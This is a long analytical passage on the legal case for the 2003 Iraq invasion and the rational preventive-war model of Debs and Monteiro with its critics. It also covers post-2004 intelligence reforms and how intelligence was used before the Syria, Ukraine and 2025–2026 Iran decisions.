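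The draft needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto to pass. On 7 March Goldsmith advised that if it failed, the government would need to urgently reconsider the strength of its legal case. By 12 March Blair and Straw had concluded that they could not get nine votes. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone told Goldsmith about this conclusion, and he gave his firmer opinion on 13 March.

The sponsors abandoned the draft resolution on 17 March without a vote and blamed France, which had threatened a veto. Goldsmith had already dismissed the idea that Britain could disregard a veto it considered unreasonable, and the draft lacked majority support anyway. Blair told a cabinet colleague that losing a vote "might cause legal difficulties". A defeat would have put on record that the Council did not share the view on which Britain was about to act, though it would not itself have cancelled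 any earlier authority.

Britain claimed to be upholding the Council's authority. John Chilcot, the inquiry's chairman, said in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016) that without a majority for military action, Britain was in fact undermining that authority.

### How good the legal case was

The argument for the war's legality starts from the Council's unanimous vote to declare Iraq in material breach. Members knew from 1998 that Washington and London treated such a finding as permission to use force, which was why France had insisted on the "final opportunity", to stop an attack from following at once. France and Russia then failed to get a requirement for a second decision and voted for the text anyway. Iraq's weapons declaration was incomplete, and Goldsmith believed that no Council member thought Iraq had fully complied. If a second decision had been required, any permanent member could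 have vetoed it and protected Iraq indefinitely from consequences the Council had already threatened. On this view, the invaders were acting with the UN's authority, and a minority of Council members were trying to take back what they had conceded in November.

Most international lawyers who have considered the argument reject it. The UN Charter prohibits force with narrow exceptions, so a state that relies on an exception should point to clear permission, especially when it helped to write the unclear text. The sponsors had also won votes by promising that the resolution would not automatically trigger the use of force. Even on Goldsmith's reading, the Council had to receive a report and consider it, and the Iraq Inquiry saw no sign that anyone had checked whether the briefings and debates of early 2003 met that condition. Goldsmith also advised that removing Saddam would be lawful only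 if it was a necessary and proportionate way to disarm Iraq, and the inspectors were offering another way to do so.

A Dutch commission went further than most of Goldsmith's critics by finding that Resolution 1441 "cannot reasonably be interpreted" as authorising individual states to use force, according to DW's *Dutch Iraq inquiry* (2010). The commission, led by the retired supreme court judge Willibrord Davids, reported in January 2010 on the Dutch decision to give the invasion political support. If its finding is right, Goldsmith was wrong on 7 March as well as on 13 March, since there was not even a reasonable case. The Irish Times' *Dutch backed an 'illegal' Iraq invasion, inquiry finds* reports that the commission also found no mandate in the resolutions of the 1990s, which defeats the revival argument too. Statewatch's *Dutch Iraq inquiry* quotes a leaked draft reply in which the Dutch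 government accepted that the invasion had needed "a more adequate mandate under international law".

Neither the Iraq Inquiry nor the Davids commission was a court. Chilcot said that only an internationally recognised court could settle the question, and none has. The UN General Assembly could have asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion by a simple majority, which Britain and the United States had no power to block. Goldsmith had thought this the most likely form of challenge, but the Assembly never asked. Chilcot did judge the process, calling the circumstances in which the government decided it had a legal basis "far from satisfactory". He thought Goldsmith should have been required to explain in writing how Blair could take such a decision without a majority in the Council.

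### The authorisation that outlived the war

Congress had settled the question in American law in October 2002. The Senate passed an authorisation for the use of military force on 11 October, hours after the House of Representatives. *Authorization for Use of Military Force Against Iraq Resolution of 2002* (Yoo, 2002), a Justice Department memo, explains that the authorisation allowed the president to use the armed forces "as he determines to be necessary and appropriate", either to defend the country against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq" or to enforce all relevant Security Council resolutions.

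Congress let the president use force to uphold Security Council resolutions on Iraq without requiring the Council to agree that Iraq had broken one. It voted almost seven weeks before inspections resumed, so its members could not consider the inspectors' findings, and the president did not have to seek another vote once those findings were available. The British parliament voted after Blix had reported on the inspections, but by then troops were in place and the invasion was two days away.

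The authorisation had no expiry date, so it stayed in force after President Barack Obama declared the war over in 2011. In January 2020 the first Trump administration cited it as authority for killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Both the Trump and Biden administrations used it for strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria, according to FCNL's *Quaker lobby celebrates repeal Iraq war authorization* (2025). FCNL, which had campaigned for repeal, says these uses were a misuse of the law. But Congress's phrase "the continuing threat posed by Iraq" didn't mention Saddam or his weapons, and Congress left the president to decide what it covered.

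Congress took years to repeal the 2002 Iraq war authorisation. Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025) traces attempts in the House from 2019 onwards. The House voted for repeal in 2021 and the Senate in 2023, but neither vote became law because they took place in different sessions of Congress, as JURIST's *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq military authorizations* (2025) explains. In October 2025 the Senate added repeal to the annual defence bill without a recorded objection. The House bill also included it, and President Donald Trump signed the final bill on 18 December 2025, ending both the 2002 authorisation and the 1991 authorisation for the Gulf War. Congress had not repealed a war authorisation since 1971. The separate 2001 authorisation, which American counterterrorism operations rely on, remained in force.

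## Why a state may attack without proof

When Congress and the British parliament voted for war, nobody had proof that Iraq was rearming. Some scholars attribute the decision to bias, and others to a wish to display American power. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, political scientists at Yale, argued instead that a rational government with honest fears could have made the same choice. If they are right, better detection might prevent such wars, but it would do much less to prevent wars driven by bias or ambition.

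### Why rational states fight at all

War destroys things both sides value, so two governments should prefer a settlement that gives each about what it would expect to get by fighting. Many political scientists therefore treat war as a failure of bargaining. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) contrasts this view with the older idea that states simply seek victory.

Bargaining can fail between rational governments, meaning governments that know what they want and choose the best option given their information. They may misjudge each other's strength or determination. Or one may expect to grow stronger but be unable to promise credibly that it won't exploit that strength later. The other may then start a preventive war, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. A pre-emptive attack is aimed at a rival that is about to strike.

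Older models assumed that power shifts on its own, for example through faster economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, pointed out that a government chooses whether to build nuclear weapons, and that this choice depends on whether it expects to be caught. They set out the full model in *Known Unknowns* (2014).

### The model

A target may be arming in secret, and a rival has to decide whether to attack it. Four quantities matter:

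- **k** is what the target pays to arm.
- **p** is the probability that the rival gets clear proof if the target arms. Under an AI agreement, this would be the chance of detecting a covert training run.
- **E** is how far the new weapons would shift the balance in the target's favour.
- **C** is what a preventive war costs the rival.

E, C and k are shares of whatever the two states are disputing, so an E of 0.4 is worth 40 per cent of it. The game has three steps:

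1. The target decides whether to arm. The weapons take time to become usable.
2. If the target arms, the rival sees proof with probability p. If the rival misses it, or if the target is innocent, the rival sees only an ambiguous signal.
3. The rival attacks or holds back. An attack stops any programme in time. If the rival holds back, a target that has armed gains E.

Suppose that E is greater than C, so the rival would attack if it had proof. The target can then gain from arming only if the rival misses it, which happens with probability 1 − p. Even if the rival never attacked without proof, arming would bring the target (1 − p)E on average. Peace therefore holds if

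(1 − p)E ≤ k

The target has no reason to arm. The rival knows this, so it has no reason to attack on an ambiguous signal. With perfect detection, the left side is zero, so peace holds no matter how large the shift would be.

If detection is too poor to meet this condition, neither state can afford to be predictable. If the target never armed, the rival would stop attacking without proof, and the target could then profit by arming. If the target always armed, the rival would always attack, and the target would have wasted its money. The only stable outcome is one in which each state keeps the other guessing:

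probability that the target arms = 1 ÷ (p + (1 − p)E/C)

probability that the rival holds back after an ambiguous signal = k ÷ ((1 − p)E)

Each formula gives the probability for one state that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. The target is indifferent when its expected gain, (1 − p)E multiplied by the chance that the rival holds back, equals k. The rival is indifferent when the chance that the target has armed, given an ambiguous signal, equals C/E. The probabilities can describe how unsure each government is of what the other will do, even though real governments do not choose at random.

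If war would do more harm than the shift it would prevent, the rival will not attack even with proof. The target then arms whenever E is greater than k.

#### A worked example

Take E = 0.4, C = 0.1 and k = 0.05, with an even chance of detection (p = 0.5). These figures are invented. Arming unseen is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on average, four times what it costs, so the condition for peace fails. The target arms with probability 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 4) = 0.4. After an ambiguous signal the rival holds back with probability 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25, and so attacks with probability 0.75. War can come about in three ways:

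- The target arms and the rival has proof: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.
- The target arms, and the rival has no proof but attacks anyway: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.15.
- The target is innocent and the rival attacks: 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

The probability of war is 0.80, and 56 per cent of the wars (0.45 ÷ 0.80) are against an innocent target. The next table repeats the calculation assuming better detection.

| Chance of detection (p) | Target arms | Rival attacks on an ambiguous signal | Probability of war | Wars that hit an innocent target |
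|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 75% | 0.80 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 38% | 0.69 | 20% |
| 0.87 | 72% | 4% | 0.64 | 2% |
| 0.875 or more | 0% | 0% | 0 | None |

Better detection quickly reduces the share of mistaken wars, but war remains likely until p reaches 0.875, when it disappears. Below that point, the target arms more often as detection improves, because the rival becomes less willing to attack on ambiguous evidence. War disappears this suddenly only if both governments know all four quantities exactly. In practice they would not, so the change would probably be more gradual.

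### Why more effective wars are more often mistaken

Here, an effective preventive war is one that prevents a large shift in power at a low cost. Debs and Monteiro found that such wars are more likely to be mistaken. In the table, p stays at 0.5 and only the cost of war changes.

| Cost of war (C) | Target arms | Probability of war | Wars that hit an innocent target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 0.83 | 30% |
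| 0.1 | 40% | 0.80 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.78 | 75% |

A rival that loses less by attacking is a stronger deterrent, so the target arms less often and more of the ambiguous signals come from innocent states. The rival still attacks after three quarters of those signals, because the target would arm if it expected fewer attacks. The share of attacks without proof that hit an innocent state is 1 − C/E, which is 50 per cent in the first row and almost 88 per cent in the last.

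Debs and Monteiro also argue that war becomes more likely as the losses from fighting shrink relative to the shift it prevents. In this simple version, that is true when those losses first fall below E and an attack becomes worthwhile. Further reductions make war slightly less frequent, because they deter the target.

### The model applied to Iraq

On this account, the United States invaded mainly to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, which would have shifted power greatly by making Saddam immune to any attempt to remove him. American officials expected an easy war because they had won easily in 1991. After 11 September, they had less confidence that the intelligence agencies would notice a threat in time, and they feared that Saddam might give a bomb to terrorists. So p fell, at least in officials' minds, and E rose.

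This explains the timing fairly well. In the worked example, two governments that both put the chance of detection at 0.9 are at peace. If both lower their estimate to 0.8, the probability of war rises to 0.69, even though the target has done nothing new.

It also offers a reason why Washington attacked Iraq rather than North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme. North Korea could do great damage to American allies with conventional weapons, so a war there would have been far more destructive. Washington also had few military options against North Korea already, so a North Korean bomb would have changed less.

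Debs and Monteiro call the invasion the prime example of the "one percent doctrine", a rule attributed to Cheney that the United States should treat an unlikely but catastrophic threat as if it were certain. In their model, a rival should attack on ambiguous evidence only if the probability that the target has armed exceeds C/E, so acting on a 1 per cent chance makes sense only if the shift in power is at least a hundred times as bad as the war. Officials who expected a quick victory may have believed it was, but that is hard to believe given the war that followed.

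Erik Voeten, a political scientist at Georgetown University, wrote in Washington Monthly that whether invading was rational depends on how the Bush administration valued these quantities. Under the same model, a different administration could have rationally stayed out. He added that the theory does not explain the occupation, which was part of the plan from the start.

### Lake's objection

David Lake, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks the model misses the most important errors. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), he agreed that Iraq could not credibly promise to stay disarmed. But he argued that the administration could not solve this problem because it already believed Saddam was uniquely evil, and that both governments had deluded themselves. He called for a new behavioural theory of war that includes such biases.

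#### Whether anyone was uncertain

In his reply to Debs and Monteiro, Lake asked, "But where was the uncertainty about Iraq in 2002-2003?" He wrote that everyone in the administration was absolutely convinced that Iraq was developing WMD. Debs and Monteiro answered that officials were not certain Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out and could not be sure of catching a later attempt in time. They said that misperceptions played a part, but that the war did not require them, so the misperceptions were not really its causes.

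The October estimate gives their answer some support, since the agencies had only moderate confidence in the nuclear judgment. Cheney's "no doubt" supports Lake. But in the model, beliefs must also be right on average. In the worked example, after an ambiguous signal, the rival thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the target has armed, and such targets have in fact armed 25 per cent of the time. An official who was 90 per cent sure after the same signal would also attack, but because of an error that the model excludes. Analysts who took Iraq's denials as further evidence of guilt made this kind of error.

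#### The cost of the war

Lake's other main criticism is stronger. The administration counted the war as effective if it removed Saddam, and ignored the anarchy that might follow. Lake suspected that it did so deliberately, because a realistic estimate would have reduced its public support. In the worked example, raising the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.5 makes an attack irrational even with proof. Debs and Monteiro say officials expected a low cost because of American military superiority and the victory of 1991. Lake objects that they ignore how and why the administration got the estimate so wrong. A model that takes the estimate as given can show that the decision followed from it, but this is a weak defence of the decision if the estimate was careless or dishonest.

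#### What Saddam was doing

Lake also argued that Saddam had deliberately kept his weapons ambiguous to deter Iran and his own Shia population. Debs and Monteiro partly accepted this and wrote that Saddam refused to acknowledge that his nuclear programme was gone. Later work on the captured records has weakened both accounts. Iraq did say it had disarmed, and the cheater's dilemma explains much of the behaviour that looked like bluffing.

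#### What inspections could change

William Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Rochester, raised an objection from within the rationalist approach. He argued that inspectors not only detect weapons but also make them more expensive to build, because a government that wants to arm can no longer use the cheapest and most convenient sites. It is then easier to persuade that government not to arm by offering concessions, since it has less to gain by arming. In the worked example, with p still at 0.5, raising the cost of arming from 0.05 to 0.2 is enough to secure peace.

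Spaniel thought the model fitted events until early 2003. By mid-February the United States had 100,000 troops in Kuwait, and Saddam could tell that the threat was real, so he began to cooperate. If imperfect information had been the problem, Washington would have started negotiating then.

Debs and Monteiro replied that Blix's briefings were ambiguous until the war began. That is true, but their explanation depends on nuclear weapons, and ElBaradei had been much clearer about those. Their better answer was that even if Washington had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no WMD programmes, the fear of missing a later attempt might have been enough to cause war.

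### Security or hegemony

All these writers assume that Iraq's weapons mattered to the people who decided on war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides the scholarship into two schools by whether they share that assumption. The security school, led by the historian Melvyn Leffler, holds that after 11 September the administration wanted to protect the country from another attack. The hegemony school holds that the main purpose was to preserve or extend American dominance, and that the weapons were largely a pretext. Stieb thinks the hegemony school probably has more adherents among scholars, while the war's architects prefer the security school.

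The security school points out that Bush came into office opposed to nation-building and made no serious move against Saddam in his first nine months. It relies heavily on officials' memoirs and interviews, and those officials have an obvious interest in saying they acted from fear and tried to avoid war. The hegemony school points to a 1992 Pentagon planning document whose stated aim was to "prevent the re-emergence of a new rival". It was drafted under Paul Wolfowitz, who was deputy defense secretary in 2003. Some in this school think the administration also wanted to spread democracy, which it saw as a way to make American dominance last.

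#### War as a demonstration

Butt (2019), in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*, makes the most direct case against a preventive motive. He argues that the attacks of 11 September damaged America's reputation for being too powerful to challenge, and that the government wanted to restore it by winning a war in front of a global audience. In his view, Afghanistan was too weak an opponent, while Saddam was notorious and defiant but still easy to defeat. Since only a victory could restore that reputation, no concession from Iraq would have been enough. Stieb quotes Rumsfeld as saying on 11 September that America should bomb something besides Afghanistan to prove it was "big and strong".

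Butt complains that Debs and Monteiro support their claim about motives with only four statements by administration officials, three from the public case for war and its aftermath and one from Condoleezza Rice's memoirs. He also thinks officials did too little to reduce their uncertainty. In August 2002 Powell warned Bush that if he went to the UN, "they might be able to solve it", in which case there would be no war. Between December 2002 and March 2003, Iraq made several offers through intermediaries, including one to let thousands of American troops or FBI agents search wherever they wanted. The administration turned them down. Nobody knows whether Iraq would have kept its word, but a government that feared hidden weapons had good reason to test an offer that could have helped find them.

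Some of Butt's evidence is weaker than he suggests. He cites the claim that inspections had removed any remaining doubt, but Blix still had open questions about anthrax and chemical bombs. Butt also quotes Wolfowitz saying the administration settled on WMD because it was "the one issue that everyone could agree on". This may mean that the weapons were a convenient excuse, or the one motive all the officials shared. Butt concedes that a preventive motive is hard to rule out, and that his account is designed to explain this one war, so nobody can test it on others.

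#### Evidence that separates the explanations

Stieb suggests that the hegemony school may explain why the United States attacked Iraq in particular, and the security school why it attacked when it did. The first suggestion is less convincing once we consider the losses and expense of war. A government that wanted a preventive war with few losses and little expense would have chosen a weak, isolated and hated enemy, and so would one that wanted an easy demonstration of power. The choice of Iraq is therefore about equally likely under either explanation and barely helps to decide between them.

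The response to the inspections is more useful. A government that mainly feared an Iraqi bomb should have become less eager for war as the nuclear evidence was discredited over the winter, but the administration did not. Leffler thinks Bush was undecided until January 2003 and sincerely used inspections to find out whether he could disarm Iraq without war. Michael Mazarr, another historian of the decision, thinks the administration had irrevocably committed itself to Saddam's downfall by December 2001. Stieb agrees with Mazarr, and adds that the administration set such a high standard for the inspections that they were almost bound to fail. If Mazarr and Stieb are right, step 2 of the model, in which the rival looks at the signal before choosing, hardly took place.

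That is a serious problem for the rational account of March 2003, though a smaller one for the autumn of 2002, when the inspectors had been absent for years. It does not prove Butt right, because officials convinced that Saddam could fool any inspector would also have ignored the results, as Lake's explanation predicts. Most of the papers that might show whether officials acted from conviction or ambition are still closed, and Stieb warns that opening them may not settle the matter. Leffler and Butt drew opposite conclusions from the same letters from Blair to Bush.

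### Whether better information would have prevented the war

| Explanation | Would better information have prevented the war? |
|---|---|
| Debs and Monteiro: rational fear of a secret programme | Yes, if it gave Washington lasting confidence that it would detect rearmament |
| Leffler: fear of another attack after 11 September | Probably, if it had convinced Bush that Iraq was disarmed and would stay so |
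| Lake: bias and self-deception | Only if officials had been willing to revise their beliefs about Iraq and the cost of occupying it |
| Butt: a demonstration of power | No, except by making the war harder to sell |

In the case in the first row, one clean inspection report would not have been enough. Washington would have needed to trust the long-term monitoring that UN resolutions already provided for. That monitoring would also have made arming more expensive, as Spaniel argued.

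The exception in the last row could have been important because even a government that wanted war for other reasons had to persuade Congress and its allies. Britain's legal case also depended on Iraq's failure to disarm. If the October estimate had described the nuclear evidence as weak, Bush might still have wanted to invade, but he would probably have had more trouble getting the votes and might have lost British support.

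Stieb returned to the question in War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*, a review of Coll's book on Saddam and the CIA. He accepts that American leaders might have avoided war if they had known for certain that Iraq had no weapons. But he argues that by 2003 their view of the regime left Iraq no credible way to tell them it had none. He notes that allied governments also misread Iraq but did not insist, as American leaders did, on absolute proof of disarmament. Mistaken beliefs about the weapons therefore cannot explain the invasion on their own.

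## Whether intelligence reform restrained later decisions on Syria, Ukraine and Iran

Better intelligence may not be enough to prevent the next war if mistaken beliefs alone did not cause the invasion of Iraq. The United States and Britain overhauled their intelligence analysis after 2004, and their analysts have since done much better than in 2002, but leaders have not always listened to them. The United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026, although its own agencies had not found that Iran was building a nuclear weapon.

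### What the agencies changed

In December 2004 Congress created a director of national intelligence to oversee all American intelligence agencies. The Iraq estimate was one of the reasons for the law, according to a research paper by the National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence officers. Congress also required regular checks on whether analysts properly expressed their uncertainty. The director's office (ODNI) issued common rules in 2007 and revised them in *Analytic Standards* (2015). Several of these rules address specific faults in the Iraq papers.

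| Fault in 2002 | Rule for analysts since |
|---|---|
| "High confidence" with no explanation | Explain the basis for confidence, and use fixed terms for probability: "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent |
| An assumption presented as a finding | Separate reported facts from assumptions, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong |
| No paper on whether Iraq had disarmed | Assess plausible alternative explanations, and name the signs that would favour them |
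| An unverified informant called "credible" | Describe each source's access, motives and possible bias |
| Dissents that readers could miss | Bring significant differences between agencies to the reader's attention |

Analysts are no longer allowed to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The two can differ, since someone who has examined a coin can be highly confident that the chance of heads is only 50 per cent.

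Agencies have also made it easier to trace a discredited report. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* tells analysts to add a numbered note whenever a judgment depends on a source. Staff can then search electronically for papers that cited a withdrawn report, which they could not do in 2005. But the report must be withdrawn first, and Curveball's reports were withdrawn only after the invasion.

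For national estimates, the heads of the agencies that collect intelligence must now assess the strengths and weaknesses of their sources in writing. Drafters must also explain disagreements in the key judgments section, where busy readers will see them.

Britain made similar changes after the Butler review. The government appointed a professional head of intelligence analysis, and the Secret Intelligence Service strengthened its internal checks on sources. Butler also wanted the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) to be someone beyond political influence, probably in their last job. The review criticised the government for publishing its own case under the committee's name.

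These rules apply to analysts, not to a president's speech, and no rule obliges a president to accept an estimate. An American analyst who suspects political interference can go to an ombuds, but normally has to try their own agency's procedures first. The ombuds reports to one of the director's deputies.

### Iran and Syria in 2007

The Silberman-Robb commission warned in 2005 that the agencies also lacked "critical information" about Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*. That year the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In November 2007 they reversed themselves, judging with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003, but with only moderate confidence that it had not restarted. Officials said at the time that the CIA had used a red team to test whether Iran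 had planted the new information, so analysts had tested for deception rather than assuming it.

The government published the key judgments, with a table comparing them with those of 2005. But in a footnote it defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work, excluding the enrichment Iran had declared. Enriching uranium is usually the hardest part of making a bomb, so critics had some reason to complain that the headline was too reassuring.

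The estimate did restrain Bush. In his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), he asked how he could have explained bombing the facilities of a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons programme. He resented this and wrote that the estimate had tied his hands.

Earlier that year Bush had faced a similar choice about Syria. Israel gave the Americans photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. Analysts were highly confident that it was a nuclear reactor, but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they could find no plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb it. Bush answered that he could not justify an attack "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". Cheney argued for a strike, but none of Bush's other senior advisers supported him.

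Israel was not bound by American doubts and destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. Israel and the United States kept what they knew from the IAEA until April 2008. By the time inspectors arrived that June, Syria had cleared the site and built over it. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, but the agency took until 2011 to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. The accusation was correct, but Israel made it much harder to confirm by bombing the site before it could be inspected.

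### Parliament's vote on Syria in 2013

On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The prime minister, David Cameron, asked Parliament to support a military response in principle, and promised a second vote after UN inspectors had reported. The JIC's chairman wrote in a separate letter that the committee judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible, but could not explain exactly why it had attacked at that moment. Cameron told the Commons that nobody could be 100 per cent certain. This case was much more restrained than the 2002 dossier. Cameron's government lost the vote by 285 to 272.

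UN inspectors reported in September that rockets had delivered the nerve agent sarin. Their mandate did not allow them to say who was responsible, but their findings fitted the JIC's judgment well. Cameron acknowledged in the debate that Iraq had made MPs harder to persuade. Some would have opposed the strikes anyway, since an MP could accept the JIC's whole letter and still doubt that missiles would help.

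Syria still faced constraints after Parliament's refusal. President Obama asked Congress to approve a military strike, and before Congress voted, Russia and the United States agreed that Syria would surrender its chemical weapons. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some capability, and international investigators later found that its air force had used sarin again in 2017.

### The warnings about Ukraine

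From late 2021, American and British officials warned publicly that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and released intelligence to support the claim. Several allies were sceptical. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, acknowledged the precedent at the Security Council on 17 February 2022. He said some people were recalling earlier intelligence that "ultimately did not bear out", but that he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. Russia invaded a week later.

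France's military chief, Thierry Burkhard, afterwards told *Le Monde* that the Americans had been right. French analysts had seen the same build-up, but thought an invasion would be too damaging for Russia and that it had other options. That was a sensible argument about intentions, but it resembled the plausibility reasoning that had misled people about Saddam. American officials said in late January that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border. This was better evidence, because Russia would have had less reason to do it if it were only bluffing.

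The warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine were easier to test than the claims about Iraq. Commercial satellites photographed the troops, and the prediction would come true or fail within weeks. The accusers were not seeking permission to attack anyone, so they had less to gain from exaggeration. The same agencies still badly misjudged what would follow the invasion, and many American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days.

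### Iran before the strikes of June 2025

For years the IAEA had been unable to confirm that Iran's nuclear programme was peaceful. In June 2024 its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that it could not give that assurance until Iran resolved several outstanding questions, according to UN News' *Iran's uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024). Iran was meanwhile enriching much of its low-enriched uranium further, to about 20 and 60 per cent, which the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) called far beyond Iran's civilian needs.

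On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told senators that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003 (Gabbard, 2025, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*). She also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that a taboo on discussing such weapons in public was eroding. As the Iran Times (2025) pointed out, US intelligence agencies had said much the same about the weapons programme since 2007.

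On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, the rules that let inspectors check nuclear material. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to see it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The inspectors have still not seen the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

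Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into a weapon and might have a bomb within months. Grossi told CNN that week that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. When reporters asked President Trump about Gabbard's testimony, he said, "She's wrong." She then wrote that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish one. Her two statements are compatible, since the first was about what Iran had decided to do and the second about what it was able to do, but the change of emphasis suited a president who was about to attack. American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

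### Whether measured uranium made Iran different

Supporters of the strikes can fairly say that this was not another Iraq. Nobody needed a Curveball to establish that Iran had the uranium, because IAEA inspectors had weighed and sampled it. The agency puts the stock at 440.9 kg, enriched up to 60 per cent. If all of it were at 60 per cent, the amount of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, would be

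440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg

The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a state to make one bomb. Dividing 265 by 25 gives 10.6, close to Grossi's public figure of up to ten. Before the strikes, Iran could have enriched enough uranium for several bombs to weapons grade within a week, and probably could have built warheads within six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026).

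These measurements rule out the main error of 2003, but they cannot show that Iran had decided to build a bomb. A state would accumulate such a stock whether it wanted a weapon, the option of building one, or something to trade for an end to sanctions. The agencies based their judgment that Khamenei had not authorised a weapon on other evidence about his decisions, which is secret, so outsiders cannot assess it.

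The better argument for attacking Iran was that waiting for proof that it had decided to build a bomb would leave too little time to act. Intelligence agencies had missed Iraq's crash programme in 1990, and they might have missed the last steps in Iran. This is an argument for preventive war and should be judged as one, including by considering the harm a war would do and whether inspectors could have raised the chance of detection. Leaders avoided making this argument by presenting a dangerous capability as if Iran were already building a bomb. They inflated the threat, in the sense used for Iraq, although the capability was real.

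### How the strikes ended the measurements

Inspectors should normally verify uranium enriched to this level every month. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law, citing its security and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). The two sides agreed in Cairo that September on a way to resume inspections. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that by November Iran had done nothing to carry out the agreement and had declared it void. Iran told the agency that any cooperation now depended on the country's Supreme National Security Council, according to PBS News' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

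The uranium probably survived. CNN reported that General Dan Caine, the senior American military officer, told members of Congress in a classified briefing that the tunnels at Isfahan were too deep for even the largest American bombs. The aircraft had aimed at the entrances instead. The Arms Control Association thinks most of the uranium is still buried at Isfahan.

So inspectors could now only infer the size of a uranium stockpile they had measured before the war. On 27 February 2026, the day before the next attack, the IAEA reported that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching or where the uranium was, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a lower chance of detection makes an attack without proof more likely. Here the attackers had caused much of the drop in detection themselves,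 although Iran chose to keep the inspectors out.

### The attack of 28 February 2026

Trump began making a public case for war in his State of the Union address on 24 February, when he said Iran was working on missiles that would "soon reach" the United States. *Trump Iranian missile claim unsupported by U.S. intelligence, say sources* (Landay, Pamuk and Slattery, 2026) cites three people who knew the intelligence, one of whom said Iran would need up to eight years to produce a working missile even with Chinese or North Korean help.

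Most of the comparisons below come from their article, the Arms Control Association's paper of 3 March, and Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026), which covers the intelligence chiefs' testimony on 18 March.

| What officials claimed | What intelligence and inspectors supported |
|---|---|
| Iranian missiles would soon reach America | The Defense Intelligence Agency had judged in 2025 that this could take until 2035 |
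| Iran was trying to rebuild its nuclear programme | Work continued at some undamaged sites, but there was no evidence of renewed enrichment |
| Iran posed an "imminent nuclear threat" | Grossi saw no structured weapons programme, and answered "no" when asked if a bomb was days or weeks away |
| Iran was about to strike American forces first | Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the US expected Iran to retaliate for an Israeli attack |

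The last claim had some support. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, testified that Iran had posed "an immediate threat", and Iran had missiles that could hit American bases. But senators from both parties said they had heard no evidence that an imminent Iranian strike had prompted the war. According to Rubio, the danger to American troops depended on what Israel did first.

Officials also gave different reasons for the war. One told reporters on the first day that the short-term threat came from conventional missiles and that nuclear weapons were an ambition. Grossi noted on 2 March that the attackers had not yet struck any nuclear facilities. That would be surprising if their urgent aim had been to stop a bomb.

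#### A passage left out

Gabbard wrote in her prepared testimony for the Senate hearing that the June strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort since to rebuild it. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) prints the full text. At the hearing she omitted the passage and said only that Iran had been trying to recover from severe damage. She declined to tell Senator Jon Ossoff whether Iran had been an imminent nuclear threat.

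The written version was not neutral either, because it used "obliterated", Trump's word for his own success in 2025, when reported intelligence assessments had described less complete damage. The administration needed to claim that the programme had been destroyed in June and was dangerous again by February, and each of Gabbard's two texts supported one of those claims.

Joe Kent, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned the day before the hearing. In his letter, printed in Axios' *No imminent threat* (2026), he wrote that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation". The letter is weaker evidence than the testimony, because Kent had opposed such wars before he took office and nuclear analysis was not his job. But it shows that a senior official with access to intelligence was willing to contradict the president during the war.

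#### Diplomacy and the aftermath

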